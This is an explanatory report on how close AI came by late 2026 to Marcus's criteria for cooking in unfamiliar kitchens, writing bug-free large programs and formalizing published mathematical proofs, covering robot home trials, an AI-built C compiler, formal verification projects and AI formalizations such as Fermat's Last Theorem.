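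In April 2026 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported progress on unfamiliar appliances. Its earlier model had cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data. The company's *π0.7* (2026) describes a test in which a robot was told to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. The closest examples the company found in the training data were two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer and some footage from a public dataset. Working alone, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task.

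The robot did much better when a person talked it through each step. The developers then used several of these coaching sessions to train the part of the system that decides what to do next, after which the robot could do the task without a coach. This is a promising way to teach a robot a new kitchen, and Metaculus's week of learning might allow it. But the task involved only one ingredient and one machine, a sweet potato and an air fryer. The same model also matches an earlier, specialized version at making espresso, but its training included data from that task, so this doesn't show that it could pass Wozniak's test in a stranger's house.

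The largest trial in unfamiliar homes took place in September 2026 and involved no cooking. Figure took its humanoid robots, running a new model called Helix 2.5, into 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. According to 腾讯科技's report *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, partial success earned nothing, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. Figure had trained the robots on these three chores, but in other places and with other objects.

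The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Without its initial training on a large dataset of human behavior, the same model succeeded only 9% of the time. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, judged that a substantial gap remained between demonstrations and dependable housework. The gap would be wider for a robot cook, because these chores involved no heat, blades or deadlines. Even so, the robots failed in 44% of attempts, while Metaculus allows a failure rate of 1%.

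Two robots produced meals in 2026. In June a SeeLight S1, a household robot from the Chinese company GigaAI, responded to a spoken request for breakfast by fetching bread, microwaving fried chicken and serving both in under eight minutes. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that this took place in a model apartment in Wuhan and that 100 of the robots had begun household trials. Reheated chicken would not count as a dish under Metaculus's rules.

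In November 2026, a humanoid from Tau Robotics made a more impressive meal. It unpacked the ingredients, prepared and cooked them, assembled a cheeseburger with lettuce on the side and tidied up. The company's founder, Alexander Koch, posted the single uncut take at four times normal speed. Edwards (2026) explains in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* that a remote operator guided the robot's AI at different levels. The video therefore shows that the robot's body can do the work, but not how much of the cooking the AI could do alone, which is what matters for the kitchen criterion.

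Some machines cook well without a person's help. China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026) describes one in Changsha that makes chili fried pork in just over two minutes, controlling the heat, timing and seasoning itself. But such a machine is built for cooking and comes with its own equipment, so it would be no use in a stranger's kitchen, where it would have to work with the tools already there.

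In September 2026 Marcus asked Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, about a forecast of a billion humanoid robots, each several times as productive as a person. Brooks called it a "hallucination". He said that no deployed humanoid was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human", and that they were improving very slowly. He gave no measurements, and he was judging robots at work, not the best ones in trials. A robot of any shape could also meet the kitchen criterion, even if it were unprofitable. Still, a robot that could cook competently in any kitchen would be productive at something, and Brooks saw nothing close to that in use.

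The kitchen criterion could count as met only on a very generous reading that treats heating chicken in a model apartment, or making a burger with a remote operator's help, as competent cooking. On a strict reading of "competent" and "arbitrary", an AI would have to cook ordinary dinners from raw ingredients, without help, in many unfamiliar kitchens. The best reason to think this could happen by the end of 2029 is that Figure's robots did better in unfamiliar homes as the company added more data on human behavior. If that improvement continues and carries over from handling towels to cooking, three years may be enough.

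## Large programs and mathematical proofs: the evidence up to December 2026

AI improved much faster at programming and mathematics in 2026 than at housework. By February it had written a working program ten times as long as the code criterion requires, but the program had known bugs. By November it had formalized some of the longest proofs in mathematics. It is therefore closer to meeting the proof criterion than the code criterion, at least if "bug-free" is read literally.

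### What "bug-free" means

Programmers mostly look for bugs by running a program on examples. This can prove that a bug exists, but it can't rule out bugs on untested inputs, and there are usually far too many inputs to test them all. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs. Checking them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

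Fuzzing tools automatically feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. They rarely catch logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work. For example, a payroll program that pays everyone twice in leap years has a serious bug but doesn't crash.

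Formal verification can cover every input at once, much as algebra can prove a rule for all numbers without trying each one. A person writes a specification of what the program must do and proves that the code meets it, and a computer checks each step. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has been proved to do exactly what its specification requires. The proof took years of expert work, and seL4, at about 8,700 lines, is still shorter than the programs in Marcus's criterion. AI could greatly reduce that work. As Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025), it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

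The checker doesn't test whether the specification is right. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will meet it. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, describe a subtler failure. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a widely used data store. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of a paper about Raft, the method Etcd uses to keep its copies in agreement. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

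No proof can establish that a formal specification captures what a non-expert user wanted when asking for a program in ordinary language. So if "bug-free" is taken literally, a judge could refute the claim by finding a bug but could never fully confirm it.

The creator of Manifold's code market called Marcus's condition "silly" and "untestable" and replaced it. In the market's version, AI passes if its program has no more bugs than a human's, with some allowance for severity. The AI may use libraries as often as human programmers do, and it only has to handle typical projects, such as a website, not highly secure code or an efficient optimizing compiler. This test is much easier than Marcus's, but someone could run it. It also fits the human-level reliability in Marcus's definition of AGI, though his remark about calculators suggests that he would want more from a machine.

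### Programs written or verified by AI

The best-documented large program is a C compiler, which translates code written in the language C into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 100,000 lines in two weeks, for just under $20,000. The copies wrote it in Rust with no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, so the compiler is more than glued-together libraries. It could build the Linux kernel for three families of processor, as well as several databases and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

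It also had many known faults. It could not build some projects, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, an established compiler, even with GCC's optimizations switched off. Its output for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs was over 60 kilobytes, above the limit of 32, so it used GCC for that stage. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Marcus had described the same problem with driverless cars in 2022.

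Carlini gave little guidance on how to build the compiler and put most of his effort into the tests. He collected test suites, watched for mistakes and wrote new checks to catch them. When all 16 copies got stuck on the same bug in compiling Linux, he had GCC compile a random selection of the files so that each copy could look for faults in the rest. A non-expert could not have done this, but few non-experts would ask for a compiler, and most of what they would ask for is easier to write.

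Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed the code. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Lattner was generally impressed and compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation, such as a strong team of undergraduates might write. His review counts in AI's favor under Manifold's standard, which does not require AI to write a compiler this ambitious.

The model that wrote the compiler is also several releases old. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, so the compiler's faults in February are a poor guide to what AI can do in December. Newer models have become good at finding bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 formalize another of the company's software packages in September. Tolmach and Klaus report that a couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. That is impressive,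 but it also means that a leading AI company's software had been in use with those bugs.

The largest verification project so far dealt with existing code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries. People had already written fuzz tests for these libraries, which check a program on only a sample of inputs. Claude proved that the programs would pass these tests on every input up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

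The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs rule out one important class of bugs in existing code, but a library that never crashes could still give the wrong answer every time. Marcus asked for new code with no bugs of any kind.

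Some smaller projects come closer. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, the programming language and proof assistant he created, and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. In Anthropic's project, AI also wrote a new interpreter for part of the Python language, with tools for verifying it. These projects combine new code with proof, as a strict judge would want. But a compression library has an unusually clear purpose, because unpacking a compressed file must give back the original. A dentist who asks for a booking system can't describe it nearly as precisely, so the AI would have to work out the specification by asking good questions.

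Under Manifold's rule, AI would probably already pass for ordinary projects. A proper trial would give the same plain-language requests to AI and to professional programmers, then have reviewers look for bugs without knowing which programs AI wrote. AI has not passed under Marcus's literal wording, and very few human programmers would pass either.

### How formalization works

Mathematicians leave out steps that their readers can supply. An example is Euclid's argument that there is always a prime number larger than any given whole number *n*. Let *p* be a prime that divides one more than the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Clearly, *p* is larger than *n*.

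A proof assistant won't accept "clearly" as a justification. The formalizer has to show that if *p* were no larger than *n*, it would be one of the numbers multiplied together and would therefore divide their product. Since *p* also divides the product plus 1, it would have to divide the difference, which is 1, and no prime divides 1. The formalizer must also show that the product plus 1 has a prime divisor. Each of these facts needs its own proof unless it is already in a library.

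The gaps in research papers are much wider. *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, by Shafto, describes a theorem whose formal version needed 39 definitions and lemmas (smaller results used along the way), although the whole paper it came from stated only 19. Papers also rely on earlier papers that may not be in any formal library. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has over two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics but only selected topics in current research.

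A proof can pass every check and still prove the wrong theorem. In an example given by Tolmach and Klaus, researchers gave an AI formalizer the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The formalizer wrote the claim with *x* as a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

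This is a common problem. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into formal statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. A person who knows both the mathematics and Lean therefore has to read the formal statement of a theorem, even if nobody reads the proof.

### How many proofs would be enough

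Taken literally, "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" covers every published proof, including the flawed ones that critics of the bet pointed to in 2022. The creator of the Manifold market *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* set a more practical standard, requiring AI to be able to formalize at least 75% of the proofs that appear in 2029 in the mathematics sections of arXiv, where most mathematicians post their papers. Before the advances of 2026, traders put the chance of AI meeting this standard at 83%.

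A third standard came from a discussion between Ernest Davis, who had framed the challenge, and the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had objected to its structure. Marcus and Brundage added it to their 2024 bet as a footnote. The AI would have to formalize 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and succeed with all 20. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. The footnote did not specify the page limit and left the final decision to the judges.

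The Litt–Davis test uses easier papers than Manifold's test but allows no failures. An AI that succeeded with 95% of such papers would have only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right, if its failures were independent. It would need a success rate of about 97% to have an even chance. The revision is the clearest version of the test that Davis has agreed to, though it does not formally apply to the 2022 offer.

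### Published proofs that AI has formalized

In 2025 AI still needed a lot of help. Shafto noted that people had checked or corrected the translations and spelled out the proofs by hand. Early results in 2026 were mixed. In February the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize work on packing spheres in higher dimensions, which a group of mathematicians was already formalizing. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, called it an impressive demonstration, but the group found the code so hard to clean up that they threw it away. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a paper from Meta in May that claimed to formalize 26 textbooks and was "riddled with errors".

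In September, Anthropic announced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and drew on a great deal of earlier work. Mathematicians had expected the formalization to take years. Dozens of copies of Claude finished it in 11 days, following a simplified published version of Wiles's argument. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as much as Mathlib contains, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

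People gave only occasional instructions, such as which major theorem to tackle soon. But in the first attempts the copies lost track of what they had done, and the work succeeded only after the researchers moved it to a platform that kept a map of all the theorems still to prove. A separate program confirmed that the final theorem matched Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the copies had not proved the wrong thing. By November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours.

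This result weakens one of the reasons for the Litt–Davis revision. The revision limits the test to papers that rest on existing libraries, so that the AI doesn't have to formalize decades of background first, but for Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude formalized the missing background itself. The work used about six billion output tokens, which would be a lot for an ordinary paper, but Anthropic's researchers also formalized another famous theorem, about primes, in three days with three consumer subscriptions.

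In November the startup Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof takes up tens of thousands of pages. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable. One objection to the word "arbitrary" was that the literature contains mistakes, and this result shows that an AI can cope with some of them. Outside experts told *Quanta* they were satisfied with the company's work. But the formal statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that the proof had gone through, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

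Famous theorems attract large budgets, so ordinary papers are a better guide to the criterion. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that formalizing a paper with AI in February was "far from trivial" and produced very poor code. But within a month he and a colleague had formalized two of their joint papers in Lean. By November more than a dozen mathematicians in his community had verified their own papers, and Taylor had written instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. He describes himself as probably the worst student in the Lean course he took, and thinks about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that the AI had formalized his papers correctly.

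### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new mathematics written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's Xena blog. OpenAI later retracted three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

The code does not always cover what the manuscript claims. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Nobody had yet systematically compared the formal statements with the prose for many of the others, though Xena saw no reason to expect them to fail.

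Where the statements match, the code is very strong evidence that the new theorems are true. By mid-October, the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had left Avigad and colleagues in little doubt that the proof was correct, though they found its prose mostly incomprehensible.

It is weaker evidence about the proof criterion. A model formalizing its own work can choose an argument that suits Lean, and if it gets stuck it can try a different argument or a different theorem. When it formalizes someone else's paper, the theorem is fixed in advance, and the model has to work out what the author meant wherever the paper says "clearly". OpenAI also chose what to publish. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. This matters because more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code,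 and outsiders can't tell whether the model failed to formalize them or OpenAI hadn't finished.

In November, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argued that the result depended on Alpöge's guidance and on Lean and Mathlib, which are built for mathematics and would be of little use in fields such as medicine. That is a reasonable argument against calling such results AGI. It is weaker against the proof criterion, which requires output that a computer can check, so the use of a proof assistant is almost expected.

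Nobody appears to have run the 20-paper test. The papers in Taylor's community come closest, but their authors chose them, probably come from neighboring areas of mathematics, and could explain any unclear step to the AI. In a proper test, the judges would pick the papers and the AI would get no help from the authors. A leading model would probably pass with a generous budget and a few attempts at each paper, given what AI formalized between September and November, most of it after Marcus had counted zero successes. The judges would still have to read all 20 formal statements to check that they matched the theorems in the papers.
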